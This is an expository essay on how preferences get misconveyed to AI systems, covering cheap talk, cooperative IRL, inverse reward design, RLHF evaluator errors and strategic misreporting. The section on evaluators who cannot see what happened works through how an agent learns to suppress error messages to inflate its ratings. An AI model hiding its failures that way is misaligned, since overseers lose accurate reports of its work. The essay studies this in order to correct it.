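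The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle about a predator that copies the flashes its prey use to find mates. Once the prey have adapted, a flash no longer makes them more confident of finding a mate, and the essay asks whether it still deceives them. On Sobel's definition it does, provided the predator could have behaved in a way that revealed what it was. Sobel judges a signal against what the sender could have conveyed, regardless of what the receiver believed beforehand. His definition also implies that a receiver who ignores all signals cannot be deceived.

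### Would she correct the inference?

We can often separate the two failures by asking whether the sender would correct the inference if she saw it. For example, if Cleo had misread the dial in the other direction and entered 27, the heating would have gone to 24, and she would have wanted to correct her entry at once.

It fails when she enters 9 by mistake, because the mistake gives her exactly the temperature she wants. If she sees both the log and the result, she may decide to say nothing. She did not seek the false inference, but she does not want it corrected, so the case doesn't fully fit the definition of miscommunication. Her entry is best treated as an honest mistake that becomes a deliberate misrepresentation when she leaves it in place because it is false and useful.

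The strategic Cleo may be willing to correct the inference by telling her flatmates that she wants 18, as long as nobody changes her entry. Another test is to ask whether she would replace the 9 with an 18, knowing that the heating would then rise to 21. Both versions of Cleo might refuse, since both want 18 degrees. They differ only in why they entered 9.

Cleo's answer would also be a new signal, and she might have a reason to answer falsely. If the flatmates punish gaming and Cleo is strategic, she will say that she misread the dial. The criterion is about what she would want, and her reply is only evidence of that.

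### Why a sender may choose to be vague

A signal can also be unhelpful because it is vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that vagueness can result from a conflict of interest. In their model, the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this communication *cheap talk* when sending a message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check the message.

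Suppose a tenant needs one particular temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. Every value is equally likely, and only she knows the right one. Her landlord wants to provide exactly what she needs, but she would like half a degree more. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they want. If we rescale the 10-degree range to run from 0 to 1, the extra half-degree is a *bias* of 1/20.

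The tenant cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the landlord believed her, she would add half a degree. If he subtracted half a degree, she would add a whole one. But three broad categories do work:

| What she needs | What she says | What he sets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16.3 | "low" | 15.7 |
| 16.3 to 19.7 | "medium" | 18 |
| 19.7 to 25 | "high" | 22.3 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15. A tenant at the first cut needs 16.33 degrees and would like 16.83. Saying "low" would get her 1.17 degrees less than she would like, and saying "medium" would get her 1.17 degrees more, so she doesn't mind which she says. Anyone who needs less prefers to say "low", and anyone who needs a little more prefers to say "medium".

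Three is the most that can work with this bias. At each border, the temperature she would like has to lie halfway between the two settings. She would like more than she needs, so each category has to be wider than the one below it, by four times the bias. Here that is 2 degrees. Three categories with widths $w$, $w+2$ and $w+4$ fill the 10 degrees if $w = 4/3$. Four categories would need $4w + 12$ degrees, which is too many. In general, $N$ categories fit only if

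$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1,$$

where $b$ is the bias on the scale from 0 to 1. At a bias of 1/4, the second category would have to be 10 degrees wider than the first, which leaves no room for the first. From that point on, nothing the tenant says carries any information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed that the theorem is correct.

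The vagueness hurts both sides. The landlord misses the tenant's need by about one degree on average. If the tenant could commit in advance to telling the truth, she would always be half a degree short of what she would like, which is better for her overall.

A finer dial or a longer questionnaire would not make the tenant more precise, because her interests would still conflict with the landlord's. She is not misrepresenting anything either. As Sobel points out, her answers can be honest but incomplete. They could equally be lies that nobody believes. If tenants always said "high", "very high" and "unbearable" for the three categories, the landlord would soon learn what each word meant. A receiver who gets only vague answers therefore cannot assume that the sender is careless or doesn't know what she wants.

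### Exaggerating to teach

Some senders exaggerate so that the receiver forms an accurate belief. A dance teacher makes a step larger than it should be so that her pupil notices it. A tenant who wants 20 degrees may ask for 22 because she knows that her landlord takes 2 degrees off every request. In a similar case from the philosophical literature, a speaker tells a distrustful listener something untrue so that he will believe the truth.

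The tenant wants 20 degrees but asks for 22 because she expects the landlord to take off 2. Whether a signal matches a preference should depend on how the sender expects the receiver to read it, and by that standard she is being honest. The outcome-based definition seems to class her request as misreporting, since asking for 22 serves her better than asking for 20. If the landlord has stopped taking off the 2 degrees without telling her, they have miscommunicated. In cooperative IRL, a model in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, exaggerating a demonstration can likewise be the best way to teach.

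The strategic Cleo cannot use this defence when she deals with the trusting landlord. She expects him to read her 9 as a 9.

### Saying what others want to hear

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's wishes under perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people who speak in public weigh their effect on the decision being made, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of saying what they really think.

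Suppose Cleo's flatmates think that anyone who wants the flat cold is stingy. She wants 18 degrees but enters 22 to avoid an argument, and the heating goes to 22.3. She is now further from the temperature she wants than if she had told the truth. Her entry is still a deliberate misrepresentation, since she chose it because it was false and expected it to serve her better overall by winning her flatmates' approval. An observer who looked only for lies that bring the temperature closer to what the liar wants would take her entry as sincere.

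Someone who hides her view may well correct a mistaken inference about it in private and repeat that inference in public, so the correction test gives different results depending on who is listening. Kuran argued that hiding views also sustains itself, because each person who does it makes the opposing view look more popular. When a few people speak out, others may follow, and an apparently solid public opinion can collapse quickly.

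It is less clear whether misrepresentation requires an intention to deceive. The philosopher Jennifer Saul considers people in a totalitarian state who have to praise the government. She suggests that their statements may not be lies if they don't believe the praise and everyone knows it. Even so, a system that learned from these statements without information about the pressure would infer that the government was popular.

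### Self-deception, carelessness and silence

People can also mislead themselves. Sobel's model covers this by treating the receiver as the sender's later self, who may want different things. For example, someone who sets her bedroom clock ten minutes fast sends a false signal to her morning self. The signal deceives her only if she forgets to subtract the ten minutes.

Self-deception is difficult to classify. A smoker who finds it painful to admit that she can't stop may come to believe that she doesn't want to, and say so in a survey. She believes her answer, so she isn't deliberately misrepresenting her preference. This is closer to miscommunication, but she would not want her answer corrected, and asking her to confirm it will not reveal the error.

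A careless annotator may click at random to finish comparing pairs of texts sooner. She isn't misrepresenting her preference between the texts, because she doesn't choose an answer for being false and wouldn't care if someone reversed it. But she does mislead her employer if she lets him think that she read them. If 10 per cent of annotators work this way, a text that careful readers prefer 88 per cent of the time will win about 84 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated difference in reward between the texts then falls from 2 points to about 1.7.

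Silence is harder to classify because its meaning depends on the receiver. Many philosophers distinguish keeping someone ignorant from deceiving him, and a person who leaves a question about her health or religion blank usually wants only to keep the reader ignorant. But silence can also count as an answer. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, said nothing and did not raise his hand when questions called for it. The court treated his silence as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

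If Cleo leaves her entry blank for privacy, a thermostat might fill in a standard value of 20. She has not misrepresented anything unless she was counting on that. If asked whether she would correct the 20, she might want the flatmates to know that it isn't her view without telling them what her view is. A receiver may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second case, a suspicious receiver may assume that anyone who says nothing is hiding something unfavourable, and so misjudge a person who simply values her privacy.

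### No settled preference to report

All these cases assume that the sender has a preference, even if she hides it or doesn't recognise it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often construct their preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose. It proposes that a person evaluates the options by each value that matters to her, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing doesn't produce a ranking. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

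A person facing this choice may have a *preferential gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. If she found the two countries equally good, an extra 100 euros a month in one of them would make her prefer it. With a preferential gap, she may still prefer neither. No reward function can represent this, because it gives each option a number. Different numbers imply a preference, and equal numbers become different as soon as one option improves slightly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

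If a questionnaire forces someone with no preference between countries to pick one, the receiver will record a preference she doesn't have. She hasn't misrepresented anything, and she hasn't failed to convey a preference, since she had none. Asking her to confirm the answer may make things worse, because she may settle on a preference while thinking about the question, and a different question might have led her to the opposite one.

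She may still be able to report part of her view accurately, for example that one country is freer and the other safer. The receiver can also let her say that she cannot rank the countries, as Christiano and colleagues did with their clips.

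## Honest failures to convey a preference, and what corrects them

A person who wants a machine to understand her preferences can still unintentionally mislead it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally modelled this situation as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (cooperative IRL). A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches her. In a simple version, she first demonstrates a task, then the robot acts alone and both receive the reward it earns.

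This makes cooperative IRL a *common-payoff game*, in which all parties receive the same payoff. Nobody in such a game can gain at the others' expense, as Cleo did with her flatmates when she entered 9 degrees to pull down the average. If the robot acts badly because of a false belief, the person loses exactly as much as the robot does, so she has no reason to mislead it. She may still send an inaccurate signal, like the tenant who asks for 22 degrees because her landlord always takes off 2, but only if it helps them both.

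Even when a robot and a human share a payoff, the robot can misread a signal she meant to be helpful, because the shared payoff doesn't determine how the robot should interpret her.

### Walking on the grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a misunderstanding of this kind. A *literal* person does whatever is best by her reward function, while a *pedagogic* person chooses behaviour that will teach the robot that function. A literal robot models the person as literal, and a pedagogic robot models her as pedagogic.

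In their example, the robot knows it may walk on the pavement but has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person who could reach her goal equally well by either route. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement, whether or not she is teaching. If the grass is fine, a literal person takes it half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes it, because otherwise the robot wouldn't find out.

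Suppose the robot sees her take the pavement, having started out thinking the grass as likely to be fine as not. A literal robot now puts the probability that it is fine at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

A pedagogic robot puts it at zero because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If she was just walking home, the robot has mistaken her route for a message.

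We can put a price on each mismatch. Say the robot gains 3 by crossing the grass when this is fine, loses 1 when it isn't, and gets 0 for going round. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot expects 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 from crossing, so it crosses, while the pedagogic robot goes round. Both cross if they saw her on the grass. On average they earn:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
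|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal person | 1 | 0.75 |

The best pair is a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot. But it is worse for the robot to see teaching where there is none than to miss teaching that is there. Milli and Dragan prove that this can never be the other way round in a common-payoff game. Let $U(H,R)$ be the shared payoff of person $H$ and robot $R$, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof has three steps:

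1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because the pedagogic robot does as well as any robot can with a pedagogic person.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because the pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because the literal robot does as well as any robot can with a literal person.

The last two steps imply that a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person. This holds however irrational the person is, provided that her attempts to teach don't make things worse. It also requires the robot to respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes.

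The theorem only compares the two mismatches, so it doesn't determine which robot to build. In the example, the pedagogic robot earns more on average when more than a third of people are teaching. A designer who expected most people to teach would need another reason to prefer the literal robot.

### Sixty people in coloured grids

Milli and Dragan found such a reason in data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Sixty online participants moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points, and each point earned them two cents. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points a step, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only from their own moves. The other group, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's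 points as a bonus. The teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

A literal and a pedagogic program then estimated the reward function from each demonstration. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic program did significantly worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal program did with the teachers. More surprisingly, the literal program did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one with the teachers. With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic program did better.

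Real teachers evidently didn't follow the pedagogic model, and the literal model described 30 per cent of them better. When Milli and Dragan made 30 per cent of the simulated teachers literal, the pedagogic program's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal program's hardly changed. But the pedagogic program would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan think the best argument for the literal program is that it withstood these unknown departures. The evidence comes from one model of teaching in very simple grids, and a better model might do better.

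### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the program a more accurate model of people does not always help it infer what they want. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either did alone, but a program that used the mixture was no better at inferring their reward functions. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can even be worse for inferring what people want.

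The proof is a small numerical example, which we can set in a hotel. Three guests want warmth, and two of them turn up the heating while the third closes the window. Six guests want quiet, and four of them turn off the radio while the other two close the window. Model A predicts these proportions. Model B reverses the proportions for the guests who want quiet, predicting that two thirds of them will close the window. The observed behaviour is four times as probable under Model A as under Model B.

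Guests who touch the heating or the radio reveal their wish under both models, so the inference is in doubt only for the three who close the window. If the observer assumes that the two wishes are equally common, model A tells him nothing about these three. Model B gives a probability of 2/3 to quiet, which is what two of them want. The probabilities that the models assign to the true wishes of all three are

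$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 0.125 \quad\text{for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 \approx 0.148 \quad\text{for B}.$$

Model B scores higher because its mistake offsets the observer's mistake about how common each wish is. The wish for quiet is actually twice as common as the wish for warmth, and an observer who knew this would score 0.148 with model A and only 0.128 with model B. Correcting one part of a model can therefore make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong. Developers can discover this only by testing the model on people whose wishes they already know.

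### When a designer writes the reward function

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand is also trying to convey what she wants. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about the one she intended. The method assumes that she chose her numbers because they produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde R$ is the reward function she wrote, $R$ the one she intended and $\tilde M$ that environment, then

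$$P(\tilde R \mid R, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta \times \text{the value, by } R, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde R \text{ produces in } \tilde M\big).$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with whole reward functions as the options.

An engineer might test a gardening robot in a garden that has only paths and lawns. She sets a reward of −1 for each metre of path and −3 for each metre of lawn, but doesn't think of flower beds, so the software gives them 0. In a garden with flower beds, a robot that used these rewards literally would drive through them because they carry no penalty. Under inverse reward design, the robot can infer that any reward for flower beds would have produced the same behaviour in the test garden, so the 0 is no evidence of how she values them. If it assigns equal probability to 0 and −20, the expected reward for a metre of flower bed is −10, so it keeps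 to the path.

The average won't always lead the robot to a safe route, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the method with cautious planning, which avoids routes that at least one plausible reward function rates very badly. This caution may also make the robot refuse to cross harmless gravel. The method also depends on the robot knowing which environment the engineer had in mind and recognising a flower bed as something new. A robot that classed flower beds as lawn would score them at −3 a metre and drive over them.

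### When the evaluator cannot see what happened

In RLHF, an evaluator can convey her opinion perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because she is mistaken about what the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when such mistakes will train a system to hide its failures.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 to her and CUDA a further 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. She dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts an extra $r$. When the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, she assigns probability $p_H$ to the agent having hidden a failure and $1 - p_H$ to it having stopped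 after the drivers.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, $r$ is 1 and $p_H$ is 0.5. A log that is silent about CUDA then looks to her like 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. The agent's three options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
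| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure looks like −4 to her and a hidden one like −2. Since training follows her ratings, the agent learns to hide its errors. In general it learns this whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r},$$

which here means whenever her suspicion is below about 83 per cent.

Making evaluators more suspicious can stop an agent from hiding its errors, but it can also lead the agent to make worse choices. With a $p_H$ of 0.9, the evaluator values a silent log at −4.4, which is worse than a visible failure, so the agent learns to log its errors. But suppose that CUDA installs only 10 per cent of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a value of 1. The suspicious evaluator values stopping at −4.4, while an open attempt averages 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because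 the open log shows that it is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the hiding *deceptive inflation* and the pointless attempt *overjustification*. They prove that at least one of these must occur if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened and the behaviour her ratings favour differs from the behaviour that is best for her. Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than she otherwise would and that the agent gets better ratings, whether or not it intends this. She has rated honestly and would want to correct the result, so on her side this is a miscommunication.

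### Matching the rating to the belief

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose applying each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe a 2017 experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for this mistaken belief could learn from an evaluator's praise that grasping the ball is good.

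In their model, an evaluator rates a piece of work by summing the features she believes it has, weighted by how much she cares about each. One of their examples concerns computer code. Suppose that valid code is worth 3 to her and a security vulnerability −10. She misses the vulnerability in a valid program and rates it 3. An observer who knows what validity is worth to her, and assumes she noticed the vulnerability, will conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. An observer who knows she missed it will see that he can't infer from the rating whether she dislikes vulnerabilities, doesn't mind them, or even likes them.

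She then notices the vulnerability in a second valid program and rates the program −7. The observer who knows what she believed can work out the −10 she assigns to a vulnerability. The other observer sees two programs with the same features but different ratings, 3 and −7. If he averages the ratings, he infers a penalty of 5 for a vulnerability, half the true penalty.

Knowing her beliefs was not enough until she had rated a vulnerability she noticed. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine how much the evaluator values every possible piece of work if the observer can reproduce each piece's true list of features by scaling and adding up the lists she had in mind.

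The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can be used to infer only an average value for the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, her ratings are consistent with a value of 11 for both, but also with 31 for a success with errors suppressed and −9 for a success without suppression. A machine that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors every time. Lang and colleagues ran four tests with a simulated evaluator in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of the three to luck.

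Lang and Forré's method assumes that the observer knows which features matter to the evaluator, which features each piece of work really has, and which ones she thought it had, so the observer only has to infer how much weight she gives each feature. These are strong assumptions. If a program can detect a vulnerability in some code that the evaluator missed, the developers could simply point it out and ask her to rate the code again.

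Lang and Forré allow the observer to use a richer model of the rater's beliefs than the true one, as long as it can express everything the true one can and the ratings still single out one answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave testing to future work. An approximate model may also be good enough. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that exact knowledge of those beliefs would have removed all ambiguity.

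### What evaluators expect of the learner

An evaluator who sees everything can still be wrong about what the system will do with her advice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car drives straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff. In the other, it takes a longer route well away from the edge. Suppose the long route is worth 0, and the cliff route is worth 1 if the car stays on the road and −1 if it falls. An evaluator who thinks the trained car will stay on the road 90 per cent of the time values the cliff route at 0.8 and prefers that clip. If the car will actually stay on the road only 40 per cent of the time, the cliff route is worth −0.2, and her advice will train the car to take the worse route.

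In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues show that such mistakes do limited damage. If the evaluator's estimate of what an action will lead to is never off by more than $\delta$, the trained system does at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best that training on the same pairs of clips could have achieved, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit is ten times $\delta$.

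They also trained simulated agents in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agents differed in how often they moved at random, and the simulated evaluators differed in how often they expected this. Some of the average scores were:

| | Evaluator expects no random moves | Evaluator expects random moves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never moves at random | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| Agent moves at random half the time | −8.45 | −7.36 |

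In this comparison, underestimating a capable agent lowered the score more than overestimating a clumsy one. Accurate beliefs usually, but not always, gave the best score. For example, an agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored 3.11 with evaluators who expected no random moves, but only 1.47 with evaluators who expected the correct rate.

To test whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly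 from the third, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study shows that beliefs about a learner can change the labels people give it, but not how much they distort ordinary annotation.

### Giving less weight to answers that look biased

Evaluators also make reasoning mistakes that have nothing to do with the AI system. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. A reward model trained on such answers will learn to score the mistaken answer higher.

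Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, respond by changing $\beta$, the measure of reliability in the Boltzmann formula. Developers usually use one value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}.$$

Here $D$ is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ sets the value of $D$ around which the discount becomes substantial, and $k$ sets how sharply it increases there. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, an answer with $D = 0.1$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 0.02.

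Suppose four annotators answer the Linda question and three of them make the usual mistake. With $\beta = 1$ throughout, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 points above the right one. If the judge gives the three wrong answers a $D$ of 0.9 and the right one a $D$ of 0.1, the best-fitting model instead scores the right answer about 3.6 points higher, so the annotator who answered correctly outweighs the other three.

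The judge has to assess the answer a person chose, not just the question, because Horter and colleagues want to keep the valuable answers of people who avoid a common trap, such as someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right. The formula would also give a misleading result if all four answers had a $\beta$ of 0.02 because the question was tricky. The best fit would put the wrong answer ahead by more than 50 points, because a three-to-one majority among people who choose almost at random would imply a very large difference in reward.

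Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions on 8 biases and the other with 30,000 test cases on 30. They generated the labels themselves instead of using annotators, normally preferring the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They report that models trained with the adjusted $\beta$ chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. For the larger set, the judge was a small language model that confused biased and unbiased answers for some types of bias. The researchers identified those types from 20 labelled examples of each and reversed the judge's verdicts on them.

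These questions have answers that experts can defend as correct, but many comparisons in RLHF have no such answer. An annotator might prefer the advice to finish a dull course because she has already paid for it. She may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, or she may care about finishing what she starts. If the judge gives her answer a $D$ of 0.9, it will have about a fiftieth of the influence of an answer with a $D$ of 0.1, and nobody will tell her. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a tension between matching people's feedback and avoiding its biases. They assume that people have true preferences that a bias can obscure, and try to recover what a person would have said without it. The judge's standard for bias is then a normative assumption, and using it to overrule people for their own good is paternalistic.

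A judge that reads only the texts will also miss some influences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions can change what they notice, tolerate and reward. Tired annotators might favour short answers, for instance. If many of them work under the same conditions, their labels will be biased in the same direction even though each works independently, and further training can amplify the bias. To correct for this, developers would need to record the conditions as well as the answers.

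### What each correction requires

The remedies for honest failures fall into five groups, which suit different mistakes:

| Remedy | When it helps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The person slipped | Independent slips, and a right answer that is more common than any wrong one |
| Show her the inference | The receiver misread her | An inference that she can understand and assess |
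| Improve the question | It left out something she needed to know | Knowledge of what was missing, and a way to show it |
| Teach her | She misjudges how the machine learns or what it can do | Her time, and truthful information |
| Model the error | Nobody can ask her again | A correct account of the error and of when she makes it |

Asking again can do harm if the mistake is systematic. An annotator who slips 12 per cent of the time will give the right answer in at least two of three independent attempts about 96 per cent of the time. But if 75 per cent of people make the same mistake about Linda, a majority of three people will be wrong about 84 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only one.

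Showing people the inference can catch such systematic errors, especially if they see a general rule and its consequences instead of their original answer. The evaluator of the CUDA agent would probably stand by each of her ratings, but she would object at once if the developers told her that the system had learned to hide error messages. The engineer with the gardening robot would also object if she saw its planned route through the flower beds. This check works less well when the inferred reward function is too complicated to put into words, or when its bad consequences arise only in situations that nobody thought to display. It also fails for the smoker who has persuaded herself that she doesn't want to stop, because she would confirm a false inference.

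Asking evaluators better questions often means giving them fuller evidence. If the CUDA agent's log always recorded whether an installation had failed, the evaluator's suspicions would no longer matter. Complete logs take time to read, so Lang and colleagues mention combining a few slow evaluations based on full information with many quicker ones. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system itself, but getting truthful answers from it is an unsolved problem.

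People can be taught about the machine's abilities or about how it interprets them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them clips of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that the clips must be representative, since a developer who hid the failures could steer people's answers. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that are easier to teach. The second step of their proof supports this by showing that, with a literal robot, a person who learns to teach does at least as well as before.

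Of these remedies, only modelling the error works on old data from people nobody can reach. It is also the only one that reinterprets a person's answer without consulting her. When annotators are still available, developers could use a judge like Horter and colleagues' to decide which answers to query instead of which to discount. They could explain the sunk-cost fallacy to the annotator who wants to finish her course and ask whether she still prefers that advice. If she does, they have good reason to count her answer in full.

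## Strategic misreporting, and what removes the incentive for it

Developers can catch mistakes by asking an annotator again, or by showing her what they have inferred, because she wants them to get it right. But someone who gains from a false inference will confirm it. The observer then has to judge how reliable her signals are, or change how he uses them so that she gains nothing by sending a false one.

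### Hiding a taste for oranges

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a buyer in a shop with an apple at one end and an orange at the other. She walks to one of them and eats it. This first fruit is free, but the walk takes effort. The seller watches, then sets a price for each kind of fruit, and she can buy one more. He knows how far away each fruit was but not how much she likes it. For simplicity, the values of the two fruits to her add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

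A naive buyer considers each choice separately. If she walks 8 steps to an apple, the seller can use ordinary IRL to infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to her, and he charges just under 8 for the next one. A strategic buyer predicts this inference before she sets off.

Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to her and is 9 steps away, while the apple is worth 0.5 and is 1 step away. If she walks to the orange, the seller concludes that it is worth at least 9 and charges 9. If she walks to the apple, he concludes, wrongly, that the apple is worth at least 1 to her. This tells him very little, so say he charges 5 for either fruit:

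| | She walks to the orange | She walks to the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Her gain from the first fruit | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Her gain from buying an orange later | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Her total | 1 | 4 |
| The seller's income | 9 | 5 |

When the buyer hides her taste, she gains 3 and the seller loses 4. The difference of 1 is what she wasted by walking to a fruit she doesn't like.

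Alon and colleagues' buyers maximise their own reward and can predict what the seller will infer, but they have no separate preference for deception. In a common-payoff game, the same ability to predict would have made them better at teaching the seller.

### The sceptical seller

A more sophisticated seller expects the buyer to be strategic. When the apple is only 1 step away, he knows that she will take it whichever fruit she prefers, so he learns nothing from her choice and prices the two fruits equally. In the example, he would again charge 5. He no longer holds a false belief, but he doesn't recover the 4 he lost.

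The buyer cannot go back to choosing openly either. If she walked 9 steps to the orange, this seller would take it as very strong evidence that she wants it and charge accordingly. She therefore keeps eating apples she doesn't want, even though this doesn't fool the seller.

Her choices become more informative when hiding her preferences means giving up more. As the apple moves further away, the sceptical seller charges more for it after she picks it, though his price rises more slowly than the distance. A strategic buyer is still slightly less likely to pick the apple than a naive one. If the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer is equally likely to pick either fruit when the apple is worth 7 to her, while for a strategic buyer it must be worth about 7.5. An even more sophisticated buyer, who predicts the sceptical seller's reasoning, can hide hardly any more than this.

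These are simulations, and Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people's behaviour would match them. They cite an estimate that people reason about each other to an average depth of 1.6 levels, so the longest chains of prediction may be rare.

Scepticism does harm when the other person is honest. A naive buyer who takes the nearby apple reveals a little about her taste, but the sceptic ignores it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was tricking them, and lost rewards as a result.

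An observer may also face someone who reasons more deeply than he can model. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) give him a way to check whether her behaviour matches his model's predictions. If it doesn't, he stops relying on his inferences and switches to a defensive policy. One of their tests is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. A receiver who detects a mismatch can start refusing offers. This costs him money too, but the threat makes manipulation less profitable, and the simulated players ended up with more equal shares. Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive detector would find deception where there is none.

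### The middle entry

The seller reacts to each choice as it comes. An observer who can commit to a rule in advance can do better by choosing one under which no one gains by lying.

Cleo could get the 18 degrees she wanted by entering 9, because the thermostat averaged the three entries. If it used the middle entry instead, the true wishes of 18, 22 and 23 would set it to 22, and it would stay at 22 if Cleo entered 9. She could change it only by entering more than 22, which would make the flat even warmer. The third flatmate, who wants 23, would gain nothing by entering 30, and entering less than 22 would make the flat colder. The second flatmate would already have the 22 degrees she wants.

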